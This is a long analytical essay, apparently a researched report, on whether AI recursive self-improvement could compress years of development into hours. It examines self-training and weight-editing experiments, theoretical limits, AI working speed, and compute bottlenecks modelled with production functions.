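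The drawback is the wait for the next training run, which for a leading model takes far longer than any edit to the code. The creators of the Darwin Gödel Machine hoped that such agents would one day rewrite their own training scripts, but left this for future work because training a model takes so much computation. Other groups have automated parts of the job. *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving agents by Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), describes POISE, which proposes and tests new algorithms for training models. However, such a system's own search procedure can stay fixed, as the compiler's list of methods did.

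A second way for an AI to change its weights is to produce its own training data. In a method called STaR, a model writes out its reasoning on many problems and is then trained on the attempts that reached the right answer, which makes it more likely to reason the same way again. The improved model then repeats the process. A more recent method, Self-Play SWE-RL, applies this idea to debugging. A single model alternates between putting bugs into real programs and repairing them, and it is trained on the results of both. As its repairs get better, the bugs it plants get more complex, so it always has suitable exercises. Of the methods in this section, this one comes closest to an AI using its debugging skill to become more capable.

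These loops can go wrong even when a computer can check every answer. Chen and colleagues describe experiments in which a model trained repeatedly on coding tasks improved for a while and then collapsed, sometimes to a success rate near zero, even though the tests scoring its programs were sound. They also describe what one research group called "scientific amnesia", in which a model keeps what it learned from each of a company's training campaigns, but no knowledge accumulates about how to run the next one. Researchers also disagree about whether such training creates new ability or mostly draws out ability the model already had. If it mostly draws out existing ability, the gains should run out in the same way as the gains from a better harness.

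### Editing the weights directly

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, tested whether a model could edit its weights directly, which until recently had seemed out of reach. They used Qwen3.5 27B, a freely available model with 27 billion weights. The model received its graded answers to practice maths problems and could write code to inspect and change its weights. It could also run itself up to 20 times in a session, to look at its internal activity or to compare its answers with and without an edit. The researchers blocked every form of training, so each change had to come from the model's own reasoning.

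The model detected that many of its answers hit the length limit before finishing. In one session 80.5% did, but 96% of the answers that finished were correct. The model compared its internal activity on finished and unfinished answers, found a direction in which the two differed, and slightly weakened that direction in one early layer. Its accuracy on new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

In a second series of eight sessions, the model could also check its edit against reserved practice problems before submitting it. It withdrew its edit in five sessions and submitted one in the other three. The best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 new problems. That edit changed one setting by the same amount in every layer of a certain type, and fewer answers then ran out of space. The sessions that produced the largest gains took a few hours on one chip, far less than training a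 model takes.

Much of this gain probably came from letting the model finish what it could already do. On one problem that it failed before the edit, the model repeated the same sentence 549 times until it reached the limit. Fixing such a fault is useful debugging, but it works only while there are similar faults to fix.

Fan and colleagues also gave the model a damaged copy of itself, in which they had overwritten eight rows of one table of weights with random noise. The copy solved nothing. The model found the damaged table, because its largest weight was 1,397 times the typical one, and reduced the extreme values. This brought accuracy back to 33%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. The model had also altered 19 undamaged tables, and without those changes the repair would have reached 55%. It could find a gross fault in its own weights but could not identify which of its changes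 were helping.

Smaller models from the same family all failed. The one with 2 billion weights made no edit, and those with 4 and 9 billion added random noise to themselves and stopped working. This suggests that models larger than the 27-billion one may do better, though four models from a single family are thin evidence. The experiment also didn't test recursion, because every session started from the original weights and no edited model tried to edit itself again. Fan and colleagues leave further rounds to future work.

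### Better systems and better improvers

A system that has become better at its tasks has not necessarily become better at improving itself. Liu and colleagues argue that researchers have to establish the second kind of gain separately, by starting the old and new improvers from the same system, giving both the same budget, and comparing the progress each makes.

The Darwin Gödel Machine rests on the assumption that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at improving itself, because rewriting an agent's code is a coding task. Its developers tested this by rerunning the system with the original agent making all the changes. Progress soon tapered off, whereas it continued in the full system, where the improved agents did the rewriting. This is evidence that the improved agents were better at making improvements. But the developers of a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, found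 that an agent's own score can be a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that this system therefore judges an agent by its whole line of descent. Yampolskiy, crediting the philosopher David Chalmers, lists the same worry among the possible limits on self-improvement: the abilities a system can increase may not be the ones it needs to design better software.

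In the eight-day run of AIDE², the agent doing the rewriting never changed, so the seven improvements don't show whether recursion works. Srikanth and colleagues tested this separately in what they called the ignition test. They had the best agent from the first half of the run do the rewriting in place of the production agent that had created it. Each agent made three runs of 50 steps from the same starting point. The average final scores were 0.780 for the new agent and 0.782 for the production agent. The new agent got near its final score after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the production agent, but the runs varied so much that they call the result inconclusive. They say that enough runs to settle it would be prohibitively expensive.

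This result is less discouraging than it looks, because the new agent came from a few days of automated search and matched a production agent that had taken people two years to build. The test also didn't compare the new agent with the stripped-down one it descended from. That comparison would have been the most informative, since it would have shown whether the rewriting had made the agent any better at rewriting.

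The clearest positive result comes from MetaRSI-v1, a system that revises the policies by which it changes its own data, harness and model. Liu and colleagues report that its creators continued from the same starting point with and without a revision of those policies. In the next period, the system gained 7.2 points with the revised policies and 4.9 without them. Over five periods, the totals were 26.2 and 20.7. The revision therefore made the system better at improving itself. But the budgets were equal only because the resources used for the revision were counted separately, and the gains shrank over time in both cases.

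Liu and colleagues treat such results as evidence about particular settings, and find no proof that self-improvement can keep accelerating. Chen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They distinguish bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside standard, from open-ended self-improvement, in which it also changes the standard or the process it uses to improve. Nearly all the papers they surveyed are about the bounded kind, and what a system achieves depends heavily on how reliable the outside standard is. They also caution that the most advanced work happens inside AI companies, and outsiders see only what the companies choose to publish.

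### Limits in theory, and a way around them

Yampolskiy collects several arguments that no software could improve itself for long. One is that any system complex enough to improve itself may be too complex to understand itself. A squirrel can't understand how its own brain works, and a cleverer animal has a more complicated brain to understand. Yampolskiy calls this the Munchausen obstacle, after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. A related argument is that a system cannot hold a complete working model of itself, since the model would fill its entire memory and leave no room for the results.

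The computer scientist Matt Mahoney makes another argument, based on algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that can produce a given output. Suppose a program writes its successor without outside input, the successor writes the next one, and so on. Anyone who has the first program and the number *n* can then reproduce the *n*th version by running the process *n* times. The *n*th version therefore contains no more information than the first one plus the digits of *n*, which grow in number only with the logarithm of *n*. After a million rounds, the system has gained at most about 20 bits of information, less than it takes to store three letters.

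The mathematics is sound, but it applies only to a system sealed off from the world. AI systems gain information from data, test results and the people who use them. Information is also not the same as ability. The rules of chess fit on a page, and a short program could work out perfect play from them, given enough time. But two programs of the same length can differ enormously in what they achieve within an hour, and that is the kind of difference that matters to the argument about self-improvement.

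Yampolskiy also sketches a proof by contradiction. Suppose a system cannot solve a certain problem, but then rewrites itself and solves it. The rewriting was part of how it solved the problem, so the system could solve it all along, which contradicts the assumption. This proves very little, because it counts every ability a system could ever acquire as one it already has. By that definition, a newborn baby can already do calculus. The proof puts no limit on how much a system can improve, or how quickly.

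His more practical objections are harder to dismiss. Few changes improve a system in every respect. A change that makes it better at chess may make it worse at poker, and the system then has to decide which matters more. Undetected bugs can build up from one version to the next until the system fails or misjudges its own successors. Some tasks also leave no room for improvement. Checkers, for example, has been solved, so no amount of intelligence can beat a program that plays it perfectly.

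The usual reply to the Munchausen obstacle is that an AI doesn't have to understand its own weights to build something better. Yampolskiy himself describes this route, in which a system has enough scientific skill to "engineer and test its own replacement". Human developers already work this way. They can't interpret the weights of the models they train, but they understand the training code and can measure whether a new model is better than the last. An AI with the same skills could do the same. Yampolskiy called it an open problem whether any system can deliberately create something more capable than itself. People have since built programs that beat them at a growing number of tasks, so humans, at least, can do this for individual tasks.

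This reply saves the second premise but makes self-improvement slower. If an AI improves itself by training a successor, every round includes a training run. It can change its harness and the code for its chips within minutes, but the gains from those changes shrink as the waste is removed. Editing the weights directly is the only method that might change the source of an AI's ability without a training run, so it matters more than its 6.6 points suggest. If an edited model were better at editing itself, and kept getting better over many rounds, the argument that years of development could be compressed into hours would be much stronger.

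## Human development time and machine speed

The third premise is that an AI works so much faster than people that human development times no longer apply. Compressing a year of development into an hour, or ten years into ten hours, requires a speedup of 8,760 times. Compressing a year into a minute requires a speedup of 525,600 times. A person who thought a million times faster than normal would experience a subjective year in 31.5 seconds.

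An AI could easily achieve part of any such speedup by working nonstop, because developers spend most of the year away from work. A person who works 40 hours a week for 50 weeks works 2,000 hours, less than a quarter of the year. An AI working nonstop at human speed would finish the same work in about 12 weeks instead of a year, a speedup of 4.4 times. To finish it in an hour, the AI would have to work 2,000 times as fast as the person does during office hours.

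Estimates of how long people would take to do a job can mislead, because people often estimate when they would finish, not how much work is involved. The Pragmatic Engineer's *We need to talk about migrations with AI* describes a team that used language models to remove a testing tool called Enzyme from its code. The engineers had been fitting the job in around more important work for two years, and expected that at that rate they would probably finish after five. Much of the time that AI saved was therefore time when nobody would have been working on the job. The company could have saved some of it without AI by giving the job a higher priority.

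### Neurons and transistors

The expectation that AI would be thousands or millions of times faster than people comes from comparing transistors with neurons. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a transistor can switch billions of times. Good and Yudkowsky both pointed to this gap. LessWrong's entry on the intelligence explosion describes a scenario in which technological progress moves to "the characteristic timescale of transistors rather than human neurons".

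In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky compares human and machine speed by serial causal depth, the number of events that can happen one after another, each depending on the last. If neurons fire about a hundred times a second, a person who recognises a face in one second does it in at most a hundred sequential steps, even though billions of neurons take part. An ordinary processor from 2013 performs about a hundred trillion sequential steps in a day. A human conversation that ran without a break for 150,000 years, with a remark every five seconds, would contain only about a trillion remarks.

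On these figures the processor is about ten million times as fast as a neuron, and at that rate a year of work would take about three seconds. But a processor does much less in each step than a brain does. One step may multiply two numbers, and a large language model needs billions of multiplications to produce each token (a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word). AI chips make up for this by doing many thousands of multiplications at once. However, they cannot do all of them at once, because each layer of the network needs the results of the layer before, and each new token depends on the previous one.

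A model that produces 100 tokens a second takes a hundredth of a second per token, about as long as a neuron takes between firings. A chip that switches a billion times a second switches ten million times in that period, so the model uses the chip's whole ten-million-fold speed advantage over the neuron to produce one token. We can't work out from switching speeds how much thinking goes into a token compared with one round of firing across a whole brain.

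Yudkowsky noted in 2013 that the number of sequential steps a processor could perform per second had hardly risen since 2004. At 17 he used to ask what would happen once computers that doubled in speed every 18 months were doing the research, but by 2013 he no longer expected hardware speed to contribute much to an intelligence explosion. He thought the first advanced AI would probably go through many unnecessary steps, so better algorithms could make it think much faster on the same chips.

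Claude has already achieved similar gains on other neural networks. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that in just under four weeks, Claude made more than 30 models for predicting and designing biological molecules run about four times faster on average. The companies' main language models, like their training code, probably have less room for such gains.

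### How fast current models work

Some large projects from 2026 give a better idea of how fast AI works in practice. In one, Anthropic used dozens of copies of Claude to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check step by step. They wrote about six billion tokens in 11 days. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run, in which 1,000 copies of a newer model completed the proof in 28.7 hours with a third as many tokens. That is about 19 tokens a second per copy, including time spent waiting for tools. In English prose, this would be nearly 900 words a minute, about six times the speed of ordinary speech.

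*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives similar figures for code. Bun runs JavaScript programs, and Sumner used up to 64 copies of Claude at once to translate its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust. At the peak, the copies wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, or about 20 each. A programmer could hardly write 20 lines a minute for an hour, let alone for days.

Writing speed exaggerates models' advantage, because they do much of their reasoning by writing it out, while people can think without writing. The time taken to finish a task is a better measure. Claude traced the crashing training jobs in two hours instead of two to three days, which is 8 to 12 times as fast as an engineer working eight-hour days. This roughly agrees with METR's finding that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

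According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new models produce text up to 30% faster than the previous version. A fast mode produces tokens up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price.

An AI that worked ten times as fast as a person, used a mode 2.5 times faster still and ran around the clock would get work done 110 times as fast as a developer. It could do a developer's year of work in a little over three days if it never had to wait for anything. Doing that work in an hour would require a further 80-fold speedup, which would have to come from faster models or more copies.

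### Why copies don't divide the time

A company with enough chips can start a thousand more copies of a trained model very quickly, whereas a new programmer needs years of education. Copies save time when the work divides into independent pieces. Bun's code was in 1,448 files, so one copy of Claude could translate a file while others worked on the rest.

Copies help much less when each step needs the result of the one before. To diagnose the crashing training jobs, Claude tested one setting at a time. With a separate copy and a spare computer for each setting, it could have tested them all at once. But however many copies it ran, it could not have confirmed a fix until it knew which setting was responsible. Under Amdahl's law, if a 2,000-hour job contains a chain of such steps that takes 200 hours, no number of copies can finish the job in less than 200 hours.

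Yudkowsky makes the same point with the software industry's saying that nine women can't make a baby in one month. Engineers could not have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. Intel could have afforded to hire twice as many researchers but didn't, presumably because it did not expect them to produce new chips twice as fast.

He also cites a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and a team of more than 50,000 people, of whom about 5,000 voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its best members could have done alone, but Kasparov still won. Yudkowsky acknowledges that Kasparov was reading the team's online discussions during the game, which weakens the example.

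Yudkowsky doesn't think AI would have the same difficulty. He blames poor teamwork largely on human limitations, such as having to communicate in speech, being unable to copy a skill from one person to another, and working in bureaucracies. Copies of an AI all start with the same skills, but they still have to coordinate. In Anthropic's early attempts at the Fermat proof, the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform that recorded which statements depended on which others, so any agent could find one that was ready to prove.

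The later run used 1,000 agents, probably more than ten times as many as the original, and finished in about a ninth of the time. But its job was easier. The agents started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas (smaller results) that the earlier project had already proved, and their finished proof was one-seventh as long. They also used a newer model. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the speedup came from the extra agents.

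Copies of an AI can sometimes shorten a chain of steps by trying many guesses at each step, so that one wrong guess doesn't delay the work by days. Anthropic did something like this in an experiment on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers worked on the problem for about a week and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best the strong model could do. Claude agents working in parallel closed 97% of it, although their result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, about ten times as long as two people work in a week. Their advantage came from doing far more work at once, and the figures are not evidence that each agent worked faster than a researcher.

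### Projects with a human estimate

For a few projects, we know how long the work took and have an estimate of how long people would have needed. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes one not yet mentioned, a rewrite of the program that runs GitHub's coding agent. The new version has more than 800,000 lines.

| Project | Human estimate | Who made the estimate | Time with AI | Speed-up factor |
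|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing crashes in training jobs | 2 to 3 days | Anthropic | About 2 hours | 24 to 36 |
| More than 800 repairs to Anthropic's systems | 4 years | The engineer overseeing Claude | About a month | About 49 |
| Translating Bun into Rust | 1 year for 3 engineers | Sumner | 11 days | 33 |
| Rewriting GitHub's Copilot agent | 1 to 2 years for a whole team | Toub | About 14.5 weeks | 3.6 to 7.2 |
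| Computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | "Years" | Anthropic | 11 days | 33 for each year in the estimate |

The factors compare calendar time. Counting only working hours would lower the factor for the crashes to between 8 and 12. The one-month duration for the 800 repairs is an assumption based on Anthropic's statement that Claude made them in April 2026.

Compressing a year of development into an hour requires a factor of 8,760. All the factors with a definite value are below 50, and 8,760 is at least 180 times as large as any of them. The factor for the Fermat proof, which took 11 days, could be higher, depending on how many years people would have needed. It would reach 8,760 only if they would have needed 264 years.

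These estimates are informed guesses, because nobody had people do the same jobs for comparison. They may also be too high because the people who made them work for companies that sell the AI. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and Toub works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

On the other hand, programmers often underestimate how long a rewrite will take. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years, because colleagues keep adding features to the old program and the team then has to add them to the new one. Even if every definite estimate in the table were three times too low, the factors would still be below 150.

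Most of these jobs also had a known target. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) points out that the old program acts as a specification for the new one, although agents tend to miss its hidden behaviour. New software is harder because people often work out what it should do by trial and error. Sumner already had a test suite that made more than a million checks and could run on both the old and new versions. The diagnosis and the 800 repairs dealt with faults that were already causing errors.

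In the Fermat project, Claude followed a simplified version of the proof that Andrew Wiles published in 1995. Wiles had needed a year to repair one gap in his argument, eventually using an approach he had discarded earlier. Claude did not have to repeat that search, so the 11 days don't measure how long it would have taken to discover the proof.

AI can also produce new mathematics, and Anthropic cites recent work on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, as an example. But mathematics is unusually well suited to fast thinking. Yudkowsky describes it as limited only by how fast people think, whereas progress in high-energy physics depends on particle accelerators that are expensive and slow to build.

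### Working time and waiting time

The two large rewrites took very different amounts of time, even though AI wrote most of the code in both. Sumner's agents translated nearly 50,000 lines a day, while GitHub's rewrite produced about 8,000. Much of the difference probably comes from how the teams chose to work. Sumner translated everything at once and merged it at the end. GitHub replaced one component at a time in a product already in use, with human review and 128 separate sets of changes, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026).

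Engineer's Codex reports that GitHub also released 135 versions during the rewrite. Toub estimated his own share of the work at about three weeks. AI therefore reduced the human effort by much more than it reduced the calendar time. Accepting more risk could have sped up the rewrite, but making the AI write faster might not have helped much.

According to Sumner's hourly log, the agents on the Bun project wrote a first draft of about 750,000 lines in the first nine hours. None of the code worked yet, and they spent most of the remaining time fixing about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests. If the first draft had taken no time, the project would still have lasted about ten and a half days.

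Claude also spent some of those later days working out and writing each repair. Other days included waiting, since a single slow search could freeze the computer's disk for minutes. The machine also ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

The Bun project gives a rough upper limit on how much of a developer's year is unavoidable waiting. If people would have needed a year and AI needed 11 days, waiting made up at most 3% of the year. The rest was thinking, typing, talking to colleagues and time away from work, which AI either did much faster or didn't need. For this kind of job, the third premise is largely right, and the time people take is a poor guide to how long AI will take. But a year's work could fit into an hour only if unavoidable waiting made up no more than about 0.01% of the year.

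Developers who train AI models probably spend a much larger part of the year waiting. Yudkowsky suggests that if a laboratory closes at night so that its researchers can sleep, their thinking limits its progress more than its equipment does. Astronomers schedule every minute on their large telescopes, so thinking twice as fast would mostly mean more waiting for telescope time. AI companies are more like the astronomers, because they keep their most expensive chips running day and night.

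Yudkowsky still expects a very fast AI to find quicker ways of acting on the world, so the total delay might not seem long to people. He jokes about an AI that takes four days to carry out a plan and complains that it had to wait 20,000 subjective years for a delivery of proteins. Such an AI would think roughly 1.8 million times as fast as a person. If it thought twice as fast, the proteins would arrive no sooner and it would have to wait 40,000 subjective years.

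## Limits set by compute, experiments and training runs

An AI that develops AI may have to wait for an experiment or a training run to finish, which is the equivalent of Yudkowsky's late protein delivery. The fourth premise is that these waits do not limit the pace of development.

### One round of development

Suppose a developer at an AI company has an idea for training language models more efficiently. The developer adds it to the training code and compares two small models, one trained with the change and one without. A gain in small models can disappear in large ones, so the developer repeats the comparison at larger sizes. If the gain remains, the company includes the change, along with many others, in its next big training run. It then trains the new model further in particular skills, tests it and releases it.

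An AI that thinks faster develops ideas and writes code sooner, but experiments and training runs still depend on chips. Developers often wait for chips that other experiments are using, and buying more would shorten that wait. Extra chips do less to shorten the time an experiment takes to run. A training run consists of many steps that must be done in order, because each adjustment to the weights starts from the result of the previous one.

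Training runs can currently take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that the run for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Even at the low end of both ranges, finishing that run in an hour would have required about 86 million chips, assuming they could share the work perfectly.

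### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law limits what extra copies of an AI can achieve, and it also applies to any other method of speeding up part of a job. If that part takes up a fraction *p* of the original time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast.

Suppose one round of development takes 225 days, made up of 135 days of code work (60%) and a 90-day training run. An AI that does the code work ten times as fast shortens the round to 103.5 days, a speed-up of about 2.2 times. Even if the code work took no time, the 90-day run would remain, which limits the speed-up to 2.5 times.

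Fitting a year of development into ten hours requires a speed-up of 876 times. Any work that the AI can't speed up must also fit into those ten hours, about 0.1% of a year. A single 90-day training run is 216 times as long as the ten hours available.

Amdahl's law is too pessimistic because it is based on a fixed list of steps. If coding took no time, a company would reorganise the rest of its work. It might plan each experiment more carefully, or put the spare effort into shortening the training run. How much this helps depends on how far extra thinking can replace chips.

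### More labour with the same chips

Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula that gives output from the amounts of each input. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, proposes this one for AI research:

progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Progress here means the pace of software improvement. Labour is how fast researchers work, counting AI's help as an increase in their speed, and compute is the computing power available for experiments. Each is measured as a multiple of its starting level. If labour and compute both grow tenfold, software improves ten times as fast. If labour grows fourfold and compute stays fixed, software improves only about 2.15 times as fast.

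Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI does research as well as experts, at running costs similar to today's, one leading company's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands, so their research labour could conceivably increase a thousand-fold.

By Greenblatt's formula, a thousand times the labour with the same compute for experiments would make research 45 times faster, so a year of research would take about eight days. Fitting that year into an hour would require research to be nearly 200 times faster still, which would take almost 15 million times the original labour if compute stayed the same.

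AI progress as a whole would speed up less than research would. Greenblatt attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which need more chips. On his figures, a thousand-fold increase in labour would make overall progress about 30 times as fast.

The 45-fold result also comes from using the formula outside its intended range. Greenblatt offers the formula for increases of less than about 30-fold, where it gives at most a 6.5-fold gain. He is also unsure of the exponents, and considers 0.3 or 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible. With those exponents, a thousand-fold increase in labour would speed up research by a factor of 8 or 126 respectively.

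METR (2026) gives a similar estimate for small changes. It guesses that researchers would need an uplift of about 3.5 to double the overall pace of research and development, and Greenblatt's formula gives the same figure. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest another way to find the exponents. If a company spends its research money efficiently, each input's share of the spending equals its exponent. They cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. With an exponent of a third, a thousand-fold increase in labour would make research only ten times as fast.

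### Substitutes and complements

Greenblatt's formula has no upper limit, so enough labour could in principle make up for any shortage of chips. This follows from an assumption about the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input can replace another. If companies use 2% more compute per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, the elasticity is 2.

When the elasticity is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, so a company short of one can get by with more of the other. When it is below 1, they are complements, like taxis and drivers. A firm with ten taxis gains little from a thousand drivers. Greenblatt's formula has an elasticity of exactly 1.

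At an elasticity of 0.5, with equal weights on the two inputs, the production function becomes

progress = 2 / (1/labour + 1/compute)

If compute stays at its starting level of 1, four times the labour makes research 1.6 times as fast, and ten times the labour makes it 1.8 times as fast. Unlimited labour only doubles the pace. Other elasticities, again with equal weights and fixed compute, give very different results:

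| Elasticity of substitution | Pace of research with 1,000 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 32 | None |
| 2.58 | 330 | None |

The limit rises from 2 to 512 as the elasticity rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so an estimate of the elasticity would have to be quite precise to show whether AI research on fixed chips could go twice as fast or hundreds of times as fast.

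### What four companies' spending suggests

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the highest elasticity in the table, 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes. Whitfill and Wu estimated it from 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period, and they looked at how much more compute per employee the companies used as the relative price changed.

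Their second calculation measures compute by the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Chips became cheaper, but the largest models grew faster than chip prices fell. If compute becomes ten times cheaper while a full-size experiment needs a hundred times as much of it, the experiment costs ten times as much. This measure gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

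Whitfill and Wu do not say which calculation is right. The first is based on better data. But if raw compute were the correct measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, and it changed the result greatly.

The data behind both estimates are weak. Staff numbers don't separate researchers from other employees, and much of the wage data comes from job advertisements and salary websites. The largest problem is that companies rarely report how much compute they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. If the ratio changed over the years, both estimates could be wrong, especially the second, because the assumption in effect fixes the number of full-size experiments. A constant error in the ratio would not affect either estimate.

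Whitfill and Wu also repeated the analysis with different years, companies and ways of calculating prices. The second estimate stayed near or below zero throughout. The first ranged from 0.89 to 2.77, and the 0.89 came from a different way of calculating the price of compute. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 would make labour and compute complements rather than substitutes, which would limit what labour could achieve with fixed compute.

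Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies could give research teams random amounts of labour and compute, then compare the results. A cheaper method would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Even under the favourable estimate, an elasticity of 2.58, a thousand-fold increase in labour would not compress years of research into hours. Labour would have to grow about 27,000-fold to make research 8,760 times as fast, enough to fit a year into an hour. The unfavourable estimate would rule out any large speed-up with a fixed stock of chips unless ideas became easier to find as they accumulated, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

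### Where the compute goes

Companies use most of their research compute to find out what works. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that 9.6% of this went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments at various sizes, synthetic training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

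The total comes from press reports on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. The cost of the training runs is Epoch AI's own estimate. The final runs would still be a small share of the total even if these figures were fairly inaccurate.

The closest evidence for 2025 comes from two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published their finances when they went public. In periods covering parts of 2024 and 2025, MiniMax spent 22.6% of its research compute budget on final training runs, and Z.ai spent 12.3%. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the leaders to need fewer experiments, since they can copy what already works. MiniMax's spending fits this expectation, but Z.ai's doesn't.

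Only totals are available for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. OpenAI expected to spend about $9 billion on research compute, and Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, even though its final training run used less. This suggests experiments still made up most of OpenAI's research compute.

Spending on compute has risen steeply in 2026. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. These totals include the cost of serving customers, and the share spent on experiments is among the figures that Cunningham and colleagues would still like companies to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration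 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate compute, and Anthropic has released one snapshot of its own allocation. It covers 13 to 20 July, when AI-driven research and development used about 12% of the company's research compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Cunningham and colleagues note that the share of OpenAI's research compute used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* found similarly rapid growth in OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents.

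This growth matters because AI researchers also run on chips, which a company may have to take from experiments. Suppose it uses half of its experiment chips to get a thousand times the labour. Greenblatt's formula then gives a 33-fold increase in pace, compared with 45-fold if the company kept all its experiment chips, so the exchange is still worthwhile. At an elasticity of 0.5, the same exchange cancels the whole gain from the extra labour.

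### Smaller and better experiments

An AI could compensate for a shortage of chips by learning more from each experiment. If results from experiments at a thousandth of full size carry over reliably to large models, the AI could run a thousand useful experiments with the compute needed for one at full size. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments in some cases, and that further research could improve their methods. But Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage of this kind gives only a one-time increase in the pace of progress. To keep up with ever-larger models, the AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating.

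Some improvements barely show up in small models. Epoch AI gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a language model needs to run. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, and its benefits were not obvious. It became very useful as models grew. An AI limited to small experiments might have discarded it.

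Epoch AI also suggests that much of the measured improvement in training efficiency may come from a handful of changes like this, which help more as models get larger. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates consistent with this, in which training methods improve 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. If so, research on a fixed stock of chips could achieve less than past progress suggests, because some of the gains appeared only when companies scaled up.

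On the other hand, the need for larger experiments may not grow as fast as the models themselves. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 innovations used in the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among those that took significant resources to develop, the compute required doubled each year. The compute used in training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Experiments are still getting more expensive, but their compute needs are growing more slowly than those of the largest models. This is evidence against the assumption in Whitfill and Wu's less favourable calculation. However, Barnett's paper covers only published innovations that worked, so the trend may not hold for failed or secret experiments.

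An AI that debugs well could also waste less chip time. Denain and Wu explain that chips used for research often sit idle between runs, while jobs fail, or while someone debugs the code. But the possible gain is limited. If chips do useful work half the time, keeping them busy all the time only doubles the number of experiments.

### More efficient training

Better code can also free compute by reducing how much each experiment and training run needs, as AlphaEvolve's faster kernel did for Gemini. But kernel speedups are limited, and Cunningham and colleagues note that a kernel running at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as fast.

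Better training methods have brought much larger gains. The compute needed to match the performance of the language model GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites an estimate that the efficiency of training language models doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Combining this with evidence on the cost of running models, Forethought estimates that the efficiency of both training and running models doubles about every six months.

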